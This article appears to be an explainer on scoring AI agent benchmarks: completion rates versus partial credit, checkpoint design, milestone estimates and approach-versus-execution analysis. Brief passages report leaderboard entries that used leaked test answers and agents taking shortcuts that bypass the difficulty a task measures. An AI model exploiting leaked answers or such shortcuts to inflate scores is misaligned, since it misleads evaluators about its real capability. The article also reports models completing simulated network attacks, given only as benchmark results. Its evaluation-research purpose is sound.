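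MLE-bench's headline figure loses information in a similar way. It is the share of attempts that would have won any medal, so a bronze counts as much as a gold. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, a place in the top 10% earns a bronze. The best result in 2024 was o1-preview's 16.9%. The leaderboard at OpenAI's *mle bench* has entries up to February 2026. Its top two agents reached 77.8% and 62.7%, but both are marked for known leakage, meaning their developers had noted the use of leaked test answers. The best unmarked entries reached 61.3%.

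Some of the leaks are simple. One contest asks entrants to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, but its data include a field for the giver's username. OpenAI lists three other contests in which the top score is barely better than the median, so a tiny improvement can decide a medal. It has postponed the repairs until a second version so that existing leaderboard results stay comparable.

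### PostTrainBench and MLS-Bench

In March 2026 the best agent on PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across four small models and seven tests. The raw models averaged 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%. Rank and colleagues expected reaching around 30% to be fairly easy, because raw models often give correct answers in the wrong format, which simple training corrects.

By November agents were much closer to the official models. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from version 1.2 of the benchmark for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. The raw model scored 15.5 and the official one 61.2. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53.7, closing 83% of that gap, and GPT-6 Astra scored 50.8. Version 1.2 has six tests and different weights, so its scores can't be compared directly with the 23.2%.

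The weights make a point worth more on tests where official training gained little. AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, counts for 24% of the total and grade-school arithmetic for 10%. This lowered the total for Fable 5.1, whose model beat the official one on writing, health advice and coding but scored 25% on AIME, compared with the official model's 53%.

MLS-Bench, from May 2026, tests something closer to research. Each of its 140 tasks lets the agent change one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimizer (the rule that updates a model during training). The agent is shown the code of the strongest human methods that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce. It can't raise its score by altering the evaluation or by making the model much bigger. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the five models that took all the tasks, with 36.0 out of 100. The best human methods averaged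 42.6 rather than 50 because no single method was best on every metric. All five models are now well behind the best current models.

Newer agents have done better than the human reference systems elsewhere. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares agents' work with human-built systems on six AI development tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human system on five and roughly matched it on the sixth.

### Many trials in place of foresight

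An agent that gets quick feedback can do well without knowing in advance what will work. Suppose ten methods look plausible for a task and only one is good. A guessing agent tries them in random order, while an experienced agent can narrow them to two. With one trial, the guessing agent finds the good method 10% of the time and the experienced agent 50%. With two trials, the figures are 20% and 100%. With ten trials, both agents always find it, so the score no longer reflects the difference in their judgment.

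The number of trials therefore changes which ability a benchmark measures. One harness that Chan and colleagues used on MLE-bench could generate up to 500 candidate solutions per contest. MLS-Bench normally allows three tests before the final submission, and Lyu and colleagues also report the score from the first test. Opus 4.6's score rose from 28.1 on the first test to 36.0 at the end, and GPT-5.4's rose from 19.5 to 27.8. The first score depends more on judgment, because the agent had to commit to an approach before seeing any result. It also depends on execution, since a coding mistake can ruin a good idea when there is no second try.

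Trial and error also has limits. When Lyu and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro make many more attempts, its best score rose on simpler tasks but soon levelled off. On a complex deep-learning task, it never beat the best human method. They also tried two more intensive search methods that received feedback from only two of a task's three settings. Scores in those two settings held steady or rose, while scores in the third, hidden setting fell.

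In another experiment, agents could decide how to spend their computing budget on five tasks about training language models. Instead of two full-size practice runs, an agent could make up to 20 smaller ones. With this freedom, four of the five models did worse and GPT-5.4 improved. A budget like this means the benchmark also tests how well agents choose informative experiments.

Agents may not compare approaches even when they have room to do so. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs, which averaged 3.8 rounds of training and 13.8 evaluations. They counted a change of training algorithm, data source or training stages as a change of strategy, and found one in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of successive rounds (2.1%). Whatever the task, runs with Anthropic's Claude Code harness mostly began by updating all of a model's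 parameters, while runs with OpenAI's Codex CLI mostly began by updating a small part of them. Agents then spent nearly all their effort adjusting that first choice.

Lim and colleagues then had a person tell Opus 4.6 to switch strategy partway through. From the same point and with the same time left, the redirected runs beat the agent's own continuation on all three tests, by up to 17 points. The size of the gain is uncertain because the unaided agent's scores on two of those tests had a standard deviation of about ten points between runs. But the final score alone could not have shown that the agent was executing a poor strategy well. Jaffe and Sherburn also account for efficiency by measuring how much computing an agent needs to match an expert. By that measure, recent progress looks several times faster than it does by final scores.

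### How much real work has this form

One argument for these benchmarks is that people pay for the kind of improvement they measure. The organisers of MLE-bench's 75 contests offered nearly $2 million in prizes, for work that included predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade. AI companies also use standard tests to judge their post-training. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, mention OpenAI's announcement in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. They also grant that automatic scoring is objective, repeatable and easy to extend to more tasks. Where a company already has a metric it trusts and can test changes quickly, an agent that improves that metric by brute trial and error is still useful, and its score is a fair guide to what it can do.

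This kind of grading covers work in which somebody has already decided what to improve and how to measure it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their contests come with a clear problem, clean data and a fixed metric, while in AI research finding the data and the metric is often part of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues add that an agent can't choose its hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by raising a score, so they turned to expert reviewers for research without a fixed metric.

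The instructions can specify the method as well as the goal. One of the eight-hour tasks in METR's pool is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. The instructions set a target of a thirtyfold speed-up and require the agent to reach it by writing custom code for a graphics processor. An engineer at a trading firm might first have had to find out whether the program's speed was a problem.

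## Giving partial credit at checkpoints

Tests and metrics both grade finished work, so they show little about an agent that gets stuck halfway. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to find a hidden piece of text (the flag) on a deliberately vulnerable computer. In preliminary tests, no agent found the final flag in any of the ten fairly easy exercises they had picked, so every completion rate would have been zero, even though agents had made progress on some. Checkpoint grading gives credit for that progress, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as progress.

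### From a worked solution to a list of checks

In one of the 108 desktop tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the agent claims back the costs of a conference trip. It has to read the reimbursement rules, collect receipts from an email inbox, compare them with bank transactions, look up an employee number in an earlier claim, and submit a form with supporting documents.

To make checkpoints for a task like this, a designer works through it or finds a written solution, then lists the results that a successful attempt has to produce along the way. For the claim, these might include the right employee number, amount for each flight and account code for each expense. Each result then needs a yes-or-no check, such as whether the amount on the form matches the receipt. Checking whether the form contains the right employee number leaves the agent free to find it wherever it can, while checking whether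 the agent opened the earlier claim would dictate a method.

The designer also has to weight the checkpoints. Suppose the claim has 19 checkpoints for the contents of the form and one for submitting it. If they all count equally, a perfect form that the agent never submits scores 95%, although the traveller gets no money. The office checkers that Shi and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, because they deducted only a few points for a wrong key figure. A heavier weight on submission would bring the score closer to what the traveller cares about, but it would leave fewer points to distinguish between unfinished attempts.

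The designer also has to decide whether the agent must reach the checkpoints in a set order. If each result makes the next one possible, the designer can arrange the checkpoints in a sequence and count how far the agent got. In the expense claim, entering the flights before the hotels doesn't affect the result, so a required order would only penalise harmless differences.

Finally, the designer has to decide whether the agent sees the list of checkpoints. In another *OSWORLD 2.0* task, the agent fills in purchase orders while a manager's messages keep arriving, and one message raises the budget limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000. A visible checkpoint that mentioned the new limit would warn the agent about the change before the message arrived. A visible list of intermediate results also outlines a solution, so the agent has less of the approach to work out for itself. Some benchmarks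 provide this help deliberately. Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe CyBench, another set of security exercises, as using subtasks for guidance as well as evaluation.

Even a small amount of feedback can change a score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks, sometimes telling them whether each submission was correct and sometimes only that the system had saved it. Telling the models whether they were correct helped most on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where they could use this feedback to keep searching. An agent told about every checkpoint it reaches gets even more information, so its score isn't comparable with one from a run without such feedback.

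Software can now help make checkpoints. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that builds simulated networks for security tests. Its agents carry out the complete attack on each network to confirm that a route exists, and a verifier derives the milestones. The system produced 1,148 test networks, far more than experts could easily build by hand. However, the milestones still come from routes the system itself laid out.

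### DeepRed reads the run record

Al-Kaswan and colleagues took the checkpoints for their benchmark, DeepRed, from public write-ups in which people explain how they solved an exercise. They accepted an exercise only if it had a write-up and recognisable intermediate stages. Each of the ten exercises has a single solution path, which its checkpoints follow. Each checkpoint records an outcome, such as recovering a password, and doesn't require any particular tool. All checkpoints count equally.

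An agent can discover a password without changing anything on the target computer, so the grader has to look for evidence in the run record. These records are long, and human raters often needed several hours for each one at first, then less than an hour once they knew the exercises. The team therefore had one language model summarise each record and a second decide from the summary which checkpoints the agent had reached.

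To test this arrangement, the team had four people label 60 run records, with two people on each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of people averaged 0.78. The best combination of summariser and judge came close, with 0.72 against the human labels, but the team chose it from twelve combinations using those same records, so the figure may be slightly too high. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement fell below chance whichever model did the judging. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suspect that weak summaries lose or distort the technical evidence before it reaches the judge. The summaries also draw on notes that the agent writes every five steps about its progress and plans, so the judge relies partly on the agent's own account.

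The team ran ten models three times on each exercise, with a limit of 60 steps. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the weakest model reached 5%. All ten are well behind current models, but the range shows that checkpoints can separate models even when hardly any of them finish.

### OSWorld 2.0 inspects the final state

*OSWORLD 2.0* grades the files, accounts and messages that an agent leaves behind when its run ends. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and each has 27 checkpoints on average. The grader compares what the agent left with the whole list of checkpoints, in no fixed order. Most checks are ordinary programs, but a model judges things like whether an edited picture looks right, and its verdicts make up about 12% of the total score.

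Two people complete every task to confirm that it is solvable and that the checkpoints cover the main work with balanced weights. Several agents then attempt it, which can reveal solutions the designer hadn't thought of. The team looks for both false passes and false fails. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route. A rigid check might also reject a correct answer because of harmless formatting.

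The expense claim shows how partial credit depends on whether the grader uses the run record or the final state. In one run of 493 steps, the agent had read the rules, the receipts, the earlier claim and the bank records by step 249, but it didn't start filling in the new claim until step 290. If it had stopped at step 250, a grader that inspects the final state would have found almost nothing to reward, while one that reads the run record could have given credit for each piece of information the agent had found.

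Inspecting the final state works better than checking a run record when agents undo their own work. An agent that enters the right amount and later overwrites it with a wrong one rightly loses the credit. With a run record, the designer would have to specify that the result must still hold at the end. The final state also doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about its progress, unless the task asks for a written answer. In this case the agent submitted the claim and scored 76%, losing points for errors in the daily allowance and for missing images in the attachments.

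### The 32 steps of "The Last Ones"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model has to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. The partial score is the share of steps completed, but according to McFadyen and colleagues, the models learn only whether they have finished.

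AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, since the three complete ones account for 96 of the 220 steps in total. If all the steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at its first failure, a model that finished three times in ten would average only about 12 steps in its other attempts. The harder steps therefore probably come late in the range, although ten attempts are too few to be sure.

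Recording where a model stopped, not just whether it passed, can also prevent a wrong conclusion. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computers, so AISI points out that the failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is weak at attacking industrial systems.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, completing "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. Neither measure reflects whether a real security team would have noticed the attack,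 because the range has no active defenders and doesn't penalize actions that would set off alarms.

### Why the two headline figures diverge

Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step it reaches, and the run ends at the first failure. The agent's chance of completing the whole task is 0.9^10, or 35%. Its chance of completing at least one step is 90%, at least two steps 81%, and so on down to 35% for all ten. These ten chances add up to the average number of steps completed, 5.9, which gives a partial score of 59%.

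The same calculation for other success rates shows when each figure is informative:

| Success rate per step | Completion rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 23% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% |
| 95% | 60% | 76% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% |

If a task has ten steps and a run ends at the first failure, the partial score can be the share of steps completed. An agent with a 70% chance of completing each step has an average partial score more than double that of an agent with a 50% chance, but an evaluator who ran each of them 20 times would more likely than not see no complete success from either. Between 90% and 95% per step, the completion rate rises by 25 points and the average partial score by 18.

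The relationship between partial score and completion rate also depends on whether the agent can continue after a mistake. If it can, as when it mistypes one entry on a form, ten steps with a 90% success rate each give an average partial score of 90% but a completion rate of 35%.

A partial score alone can't reveal the completion rate. Suppose an agent scores 55%. It may have finished half of its tasks and done a tenth of the work on each of the others, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Or it may have earned 55% on every task and finished none. The first agent produces usable work half the time, while the second always leaves something for a person to complete. In general:

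partial score = completion rate + (1 − completion rate) × average score on unfinished tasks

If an evaluator publishes both the completion rate and the partial score, a reader can calculate an agent's average score on the tasks it didn't finish. The best agent at the release of *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, so it averaged 43% on the rest. In the table below, the first three rows come from the benchmark's team, and the others come from Steel, which keeps a public leaderboard. The last column gives the average on unfinished tasks, calculated with the formula.

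| Agent | Completion rate | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |

Partial scores and the number of tasks finished can rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks, and the same is true of Sai compared with Opus 5. Rows from different sources are only roughly comparable, because an August release of the benchmark changed both tasks and grading, and Anthropic changed them further for its Fable 5.1 run. The benchmark's team advises comparing results only within the same release.

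Evaluators disagree about whether to lead with the completion rate or the partial score. Epoch AI charts the completion rate and keeps the partial score in its downloadable data. Steel ranks agents by partial score because, it argues, that score separates them better while completion rates are low. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark. Steel identifies this as a partial score on a subset of the tasks and lists no completion rate beside it. A reader who mistook the 72.6% for a completion rate would greatly overestimate how often the agent finishes a task.

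The average checkpoint pass rate isn't enough to calculate a completion rate. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the credit. If it had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would finish fewer than one task in ten million. It finished about one in five, because successes and failures cluster within tasks. Some tasks suited the agent and it passed every checkpoint, while in others a single misunderstanding probably made it fail many at once.

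### What early checkpoints are worth

Partial scores are most useful when agents have the same completion rate. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, a results page from a partner in *OSWORLD 2.0*, lists three configurations that each completed 4.6% of the tasks. Their partial scores separate Claude Sonnet 4.6 with medium reasoning effort, at 14.2%, from Sonnet with maximum effort, at 20%, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 20.3%.

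The value of a few extra points is less clear, because early checkpoints tend to be easier. In DeepRed, many agents made progress exploring the target but failed at the later stages. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, then tended to get lost, repeat failing commands or start again. An agent that reached 35% of the checkpoints had therefore probably overcome less than 35% of the difficulty. *RangeFactory* also found a large gap between getting into a first computer and sustaining an attack across several.

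The desktop results show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 wrote about 37,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task and Opus 4.8 about 224,000. Opus's partial score was only about five points higher, but it finished over 50% more tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that strong agents all reach a similar level of partial progress with fairly few tokens, and that Opus is better at turning this progress into finished work. None of the four models compared completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which would each take a person more than about two and three-quarter hours, but their partial scores on these tasks stayed high.

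A partial score also doesn't measure how much of a person's work the agent has saved. The traveller whose expense claim scored 76% doesn't know which quarter is wrong and may have to check every entry against the receipts. The completion rate is a better guide for somebody who wants to delegate claims. A developer who wants to know whether a new model has improved may learn more from the partial score, especially if the checkpoints are weighted so that easy ones don't dominate it.

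Checkpoints show where a run lost credit, but often not why. An agent may miss a checkpoint about a tutorial because it misread the tutorial, or because it failed earlier and never opened it. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore uses the run records of three models to label each difficulty as handled, blocked (the agent reached it and failed because of it) or untested.

### Estimating a success rate too low to observe

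An agent that succeeds once in 500 attempts will probably fail every one of the 20 or 50 attempts that an evaluator can afford. For dangerous abilities, though, there is a big difference between one in 500 and never. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to estimate such rates in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The evaluator divides the task into successive milestones and measures how often the agent gets from each one to the next. Where the agent rarely gets far enough by itself, the evaluator starts it from a state in which the earlier milestones are already complete. The estimate is the product of these rates:

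success rate = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × … × P(last milestone, given all earlier ones)

Suppose a task has four milestones and the evaluator makes 20 attempts at each. The agent passes 10, 4, 2 and 4 times, which gives rates of 50%, 20%, 10% and 20%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated 0.2% chance of completing the whole task. At that rate, 500 full attempts would produce one success on average, but the evaluator made only 80 short attempts to get the estimate. The estimate is rough, because one fewer pass at the third milestone would halve it. With no passes there, it would be zero, although the agent might still succeed occasionally.

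The method assumes that every successful run passes through all the milestones in the same order. Suppose that in another 1% of full runs the agent reaches the goal by a route that skips the second milestone. The true success rate is then 1.2%, six times the estimate. This kind of error is bad for a safety test because it makes the agent look less capable than it is.

Multiplying the pass rates at each milestone to estimate how often an agent finishes a task assumes that its chance of passing the next milestone doesn't depend on how it reached the last one. Suppose half the runs that reach the first milestone leave orderly files and then pass the second 40% of the time, while the other half leave disorganized files and never pass. An agent continuing from its own work then passes the second milestone 20% of the time. If the evaluator instead starts every attempt from a prepared state with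 orderly files, the measured rate is 40%, and the final estimate is twice what it should be. A prepared state can also make the estimate too low if it lacks information the agent would have gathered along the way.

### Routes that the designer did not foresee

Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that a write-up may skip steps, merge several into one or describe only one of several possible solutions. Checkpoints based on it would then miss legitimate progress. They recommend a separate sequence of checkpoints for each solution and report that the problem didn't arise in the runs they checked by hand. That is reassuring about DeepRed, but it is weak evidence about tasks with several solutions, because they had chosen exercises with only one.

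*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, replaces the single sequence with a tree that records which stages depend on which others. A tree can represent branching routes, but only those its designers thought of.

*OSWORLD 2.0* does not require checkpoints to be reached in a fixed order, which allows for different solutions. An agent could complete one task either by clicking through the application or by editing the underlying data. In another, which uses the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, GPT-5.5 reached the required score with a script that read the picture and sent the key presses. In a third, the agent had to choose a hotel room on a booking site where a moving advertisement got in the way. After repeated trouble with the page, GPT-5.5 found the site's internal commands, called them directly and got full marks. Grading against a checklist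 of expected clicks would have failed the unconventional solution to each task.

Full marks are harder to justify when an unusual route avoids the difficulty the task was meant to test. The dinosaur game was meant to test whether an agent that works from screenshots can react to a moving scene, but the script made reacting unnecessary. The benchmark's team labelled that difficulty "untested" in this run, but the score doesn't reflect the label.

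Letting agents reach checkpoints in any order also doesn't help if a different route leads to a different final state. In one presentation task, GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial on an animation effect and understood which features it used, but produced the effect as a series of ready-made pictures. It lost credit because the tutorial and the grader required editable objects. That is reasonable if the user wants to change the slides later, but too strict if they only want to show them. In a visa application, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, asked for a new certificate and submitted the form. It still lost points, which the team attributes to a fault in how the grader converted equivalent answers to a standard form.

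Under order-free scoring, agents don't lose credit for producing the expected results in an unexpected order or by unexpected means. They can still lose credit if they reach a good solution with different end results, or if they make real progress towards such a solution without reaching any of the listed results.

AISI's hardest range, "Zero Energy", has no checkpoints. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that it has stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted way in. Without a known solution, the designers had no list of steps to count and gave the agents one final objective. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6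 Sol never did.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the range's designers intended models to take over the outer computers first, but a configuration mistake let them reach protected internal systems without doing so. Checkpoints for the outer computers would have marked successful runs as incomplete. Grading on the single objective avoided that error but left the two successful models tied at 100%. Only time and cost separated them, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored zero whether it had nearly reached the objective or barely started.

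## Why the choice of approach is hard to score

A single final objective, like the one in "Zero Energy", lets agents choose their own approach, but it gives the same zero to an agent with a hopeless plan and to one that made mistakes carrying out a good plan. More generally, a designer has to specify a task precisely to grade it automatically, and a precise specification often gives the approach away. Checkpoints assume a particular approach, while a final result also reflects execution and luck. The value of a choice depends on what the rejected options would have produced, which evaluators rarely observe, and the deciding evidence may come long after the choice. Each of these claims is true of many tasks but not all, and research mathematics is an exception to nearly every one.

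### Precise instructions can leave the method open

SWE-Bench Pro names the functions that its hidden tests expect, and METR's trading task names the technique that the agent must use. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reveals less. Its 54 tasks come from vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to run language models for many users at once. Each task description identifies the bottleneck but doesn't reveal the fix. An engineer would normally have to find the bottleneck first, so the description still settles part of the approach.

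A specification can also be precise about the result and leave the method open. In *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the agent gets a program and a performance test, and must make the test run faster without changing the program's output. It succeeds if its version runs at least 95% as fast as an expert developer's. The test doesn't show where the program loses time, and agents often misdiagnosed the cause. Precise grading therefore reveals the approach to the agent mainly when the grader depends on details of the implementation, such as function names, which a grader that measures speed doesn't need.

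Even when a benchmark leaves the choice of approach open, that choice may have little effect on the score. The best model that Shetty and colleagues tested in 2025 succeeded on fewer than 5% of the 102 tasks. When they gave one model, o4-mini, descriptions of the expert's strategy and the changes to make in each file, its success rate reached only 5.7%. An agent that can carry out a correct plan only 5.7% of the time would lose about three percentage points by choosing the wrong plan half the time. Letting o4-mini attempt each task eight times and counting any success helped more, raising its score from under 4% to over 12%.

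### One result, several causes

Designers could try to grade the choice directly by checking whether the agent chose the same approach as an expert. Nangia and colleagues did this alongside their speed measurements. A model judge compared each agent's changes with the human developer's and decided whether the agent had worked on the same part of the program. A result counted as good if it was no more than 5% worse than the human's. The table covers the 39 vLLM tasks. TRAE is a harness that the team ran with two models.

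| Agent | Same part, good result | Same part, poor result | Different part, good result | Different part, poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Codex CLI | 8 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| TRAE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| TRAE with GPT-5 | 7 | 27 | 1 | 4 |

Codex CLI and TRAE with Sonnet 4.5 both got good results on 13 tasks, so a grader that measured only speed would give them the same score. But Codex CLI got five of those results by changing a different part of the program, and TRAE got two that way. TRAE with GPT-5 worked on the right part in 34 tasks, more than any other agent, but got a good result in only seven of them.

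Nangia and colleagues call it a "lucky win" when an agent gets a good result by changing a different part of the program than the developer did. That may be unfair to some agents, because a program can have more than one real bottleneck and the developer fixed only one. Using the developer's approach is also a poor predictor of success. On the vLLM tasks, TRAE with GPT-5 used the developer's technique most often but succeeded least. Claude Code succeeded most but rarely used that technique, so a checkpoint that required it would have penalised the best agent.

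### Two agents with the same score

Two agents can get the same final score even if one is better at choosing an approach and the other is better at executing it. Suppose agent A picks the right approach 80% of the time and executes a right approach successfully 50% of the time, while agent B picks the right approach 50% of the time and executes it successfully 80% of the time. Both score 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Running more tasks would only measure that 40% more precisely. If each agent got three complete attempts at every task and any success counted, they would still be tied, at 78%.

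An evaluator can separate them by running the tasks again and telling both agents the right approach. A then scores 50% and B scores 80%. Dividing the unaided score by the aided one recovers how often each agent picks the right approach by itself:

rate of right choices = unaided score / score when told the approach

For A this gives 40/50, or 80%, and for B it gives 40/80, or 50%.

The formula assumes that a wrong approach never succeeds, and that being told the approach doesn't change how well an agent executes it. It also assumes, less obviously, that approaches which are hard to find are no harder to execute. Suppose agent C always finds the approach on half of its tasks and succeeds on 80% of those. On the other half it never finds the approach, and would succeed only 20% of the time if told. C scores 40% unaided and 50% when told, the same as A. The formula therefore gives 80% again,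 although C finds the right approach only half the time.

Quick retries can hide differences in how well agents choose an approach. Suppose agent A picks the right approach 80% of the time and agent B 50%, and each can quickly test whether an approach is promising. With three independent tries before it has to execute an approach, A's chance of finding the right one rises to 1 − 0.2³, or 99%, and B's to 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to about 12.

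| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score unaided | 40% | 40% |
| Score when told the approach | 50% | 80% |
| Score with three tries at the approach | 50% | 70% |

With retries, B leads by 20 points, entirely because it executes better. A benchmark that allows many quick trials can therefore rank agents mostly by execution, even though its instructions leave the approach open.

### Giving real models the approach

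*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 83 programming contest problems. Each problem came with an editorial, in which the person who set or tested the problem explains the right algorithm. The 19 models wrote each program in a single attempt without tools, so this tested models rather than agents. The last column applies the formula to four of the models.

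| Model | Unaided | With the expert's editorial | Estimated rate of right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 83.1% | 81% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 72.3% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 48.2% | 35% |

Without the editorials, o3 solved seven more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with them it solved seven fewer. This suggests that Gemini was the better programmer and o3 was better at finding algorithms, a difference the ordinary score would not have shown. However, seven problems is a small margin, and the estimates also depend on the three assumptions.

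The formula assumes that wrong approaches never succeed. This was nearly true of the contest problems. An expert competitor examined 22 plans that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written before coding. None of the seven wrong plans led to a program that passed, while 12 of the 15 right ones did. The sample is small, but the contests' full test suites make it hard for a wrong algorithm to pass. The assumption fails for vLLM, where 12 of the 30 attempts that changed a different part of the program got a good result. If wrong approaches succeeded 20% of the time, agent B would score 50% unaided, and the formula would put its rate of right choices at 63%, when the true rate is 50%.

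The wording of a plan can evidently affect how well a model executes it, which makes the choice of approach hard to score separately. DeepSeek-R1 solved 28.9% of the problems unaided, 43.4% with an expert's editorial, and 45.8% when it wrote its own editorial first. Dividing 45.8% by 43.4% to estimate how often the model chose the right approach gives 106%, which is impossible. The estimate wrongly assumes that telling the model the approach doesn't change its execution. One likely reason for the result is that the experts wrote for readers who already knew the standard contest techniques, while the models' own editorials spelled out more of the steps.

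The contest results contradict the formula's assumption that hard-to-find approaches are no harder to execute than others. On the easiest third of the problems, the models averaged 41.3% unaided and 59.9% with the editorial. On the hardest third, they averaged 8.0% and 16.5%, so even a correct plan usually wasn't enough. The resulting error seems modest here, since applying the formula to all the problems together gives 62%, while applying it to each third separately and averaging gives 58%. However, differences between individual problems could hide a larger error.

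It is also hard to control how much of the task a hint completes for the agent. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received one record-setting program and had to match the speed of the next. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human improvement on average. In one set of runs, o3-mini recovered 40% with a hint in pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), 22% with a prose description, and 17% with a hint resembling a short research paper. All three hints described the same improvement, but pseudocode also provides part of the execution, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with the choice of approach.

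Hints can also hurt performance. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with any single hint than with none, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it wrote faulty code when it attempted the complicated changes the hints described. Dividing its unaided score by its aided score would again give a rate above 100%.

These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but a large gain from a hint is still informative. In Pan, Liu and colleagues' *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), correct advice at key decisions raised an agent's success rate on 41 coding tasks from 14.6% to 39.0%. The agent could evidently carry out many solutions that it didn't find by itself.

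### The options that nobody tried

Comparing scores with and without the approach shows whether an agent's choices lowered its score overall, but not whether one particular choice was good. Suppose an agent speeds up a program by 10%. Its approach was a good choice if the alternatives would have gained 5%, but a poor one if any of them would have gained 40%. An ordinary run doesn't show what the alternatives would have gained. The homeowner with the damp wall has the same difficulty, because if the wall dries after somebody clears the gutter, the gutter may have been at fault or the rain may have stopped.

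One way to score a choice of approach is to carry out the rejected options as well. Pan and colleagues look for separate runs of the same task that went in different directions. Lim and colleagues made a similar comparison possible by having a person tell Opus 4.6 to switch strategy partway through a run. Such comparisons take many runs because a single failure is weak evidence that an approach is bad. If an agent succeeds with a good approach half the time, an evaluator needs five runs for a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. Testing four options this way takes 20 runs to grade a single decision.

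A sensible choice can still turn out worse by chance. Suppose one option works 70% of the time and another 30%. If an evaluator tries each once and only one works, it will be the weaker option about 16% of the time. An expert could instead estimate what the other options would have produced, but experts may favour the approach they took themselves. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their method, which asks a paper's authors to grade an agent's work on the question their paper addressed.

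Evidence of which approach was better may also emerge only after the benchmark has ended. Hastily written code and well-organised code can pass the same tests, and the difference may appear only when somebody has to change the program a year later. A longer benchmark could capture that difference, but its result would also depend on everything else the agent did in the meantime.

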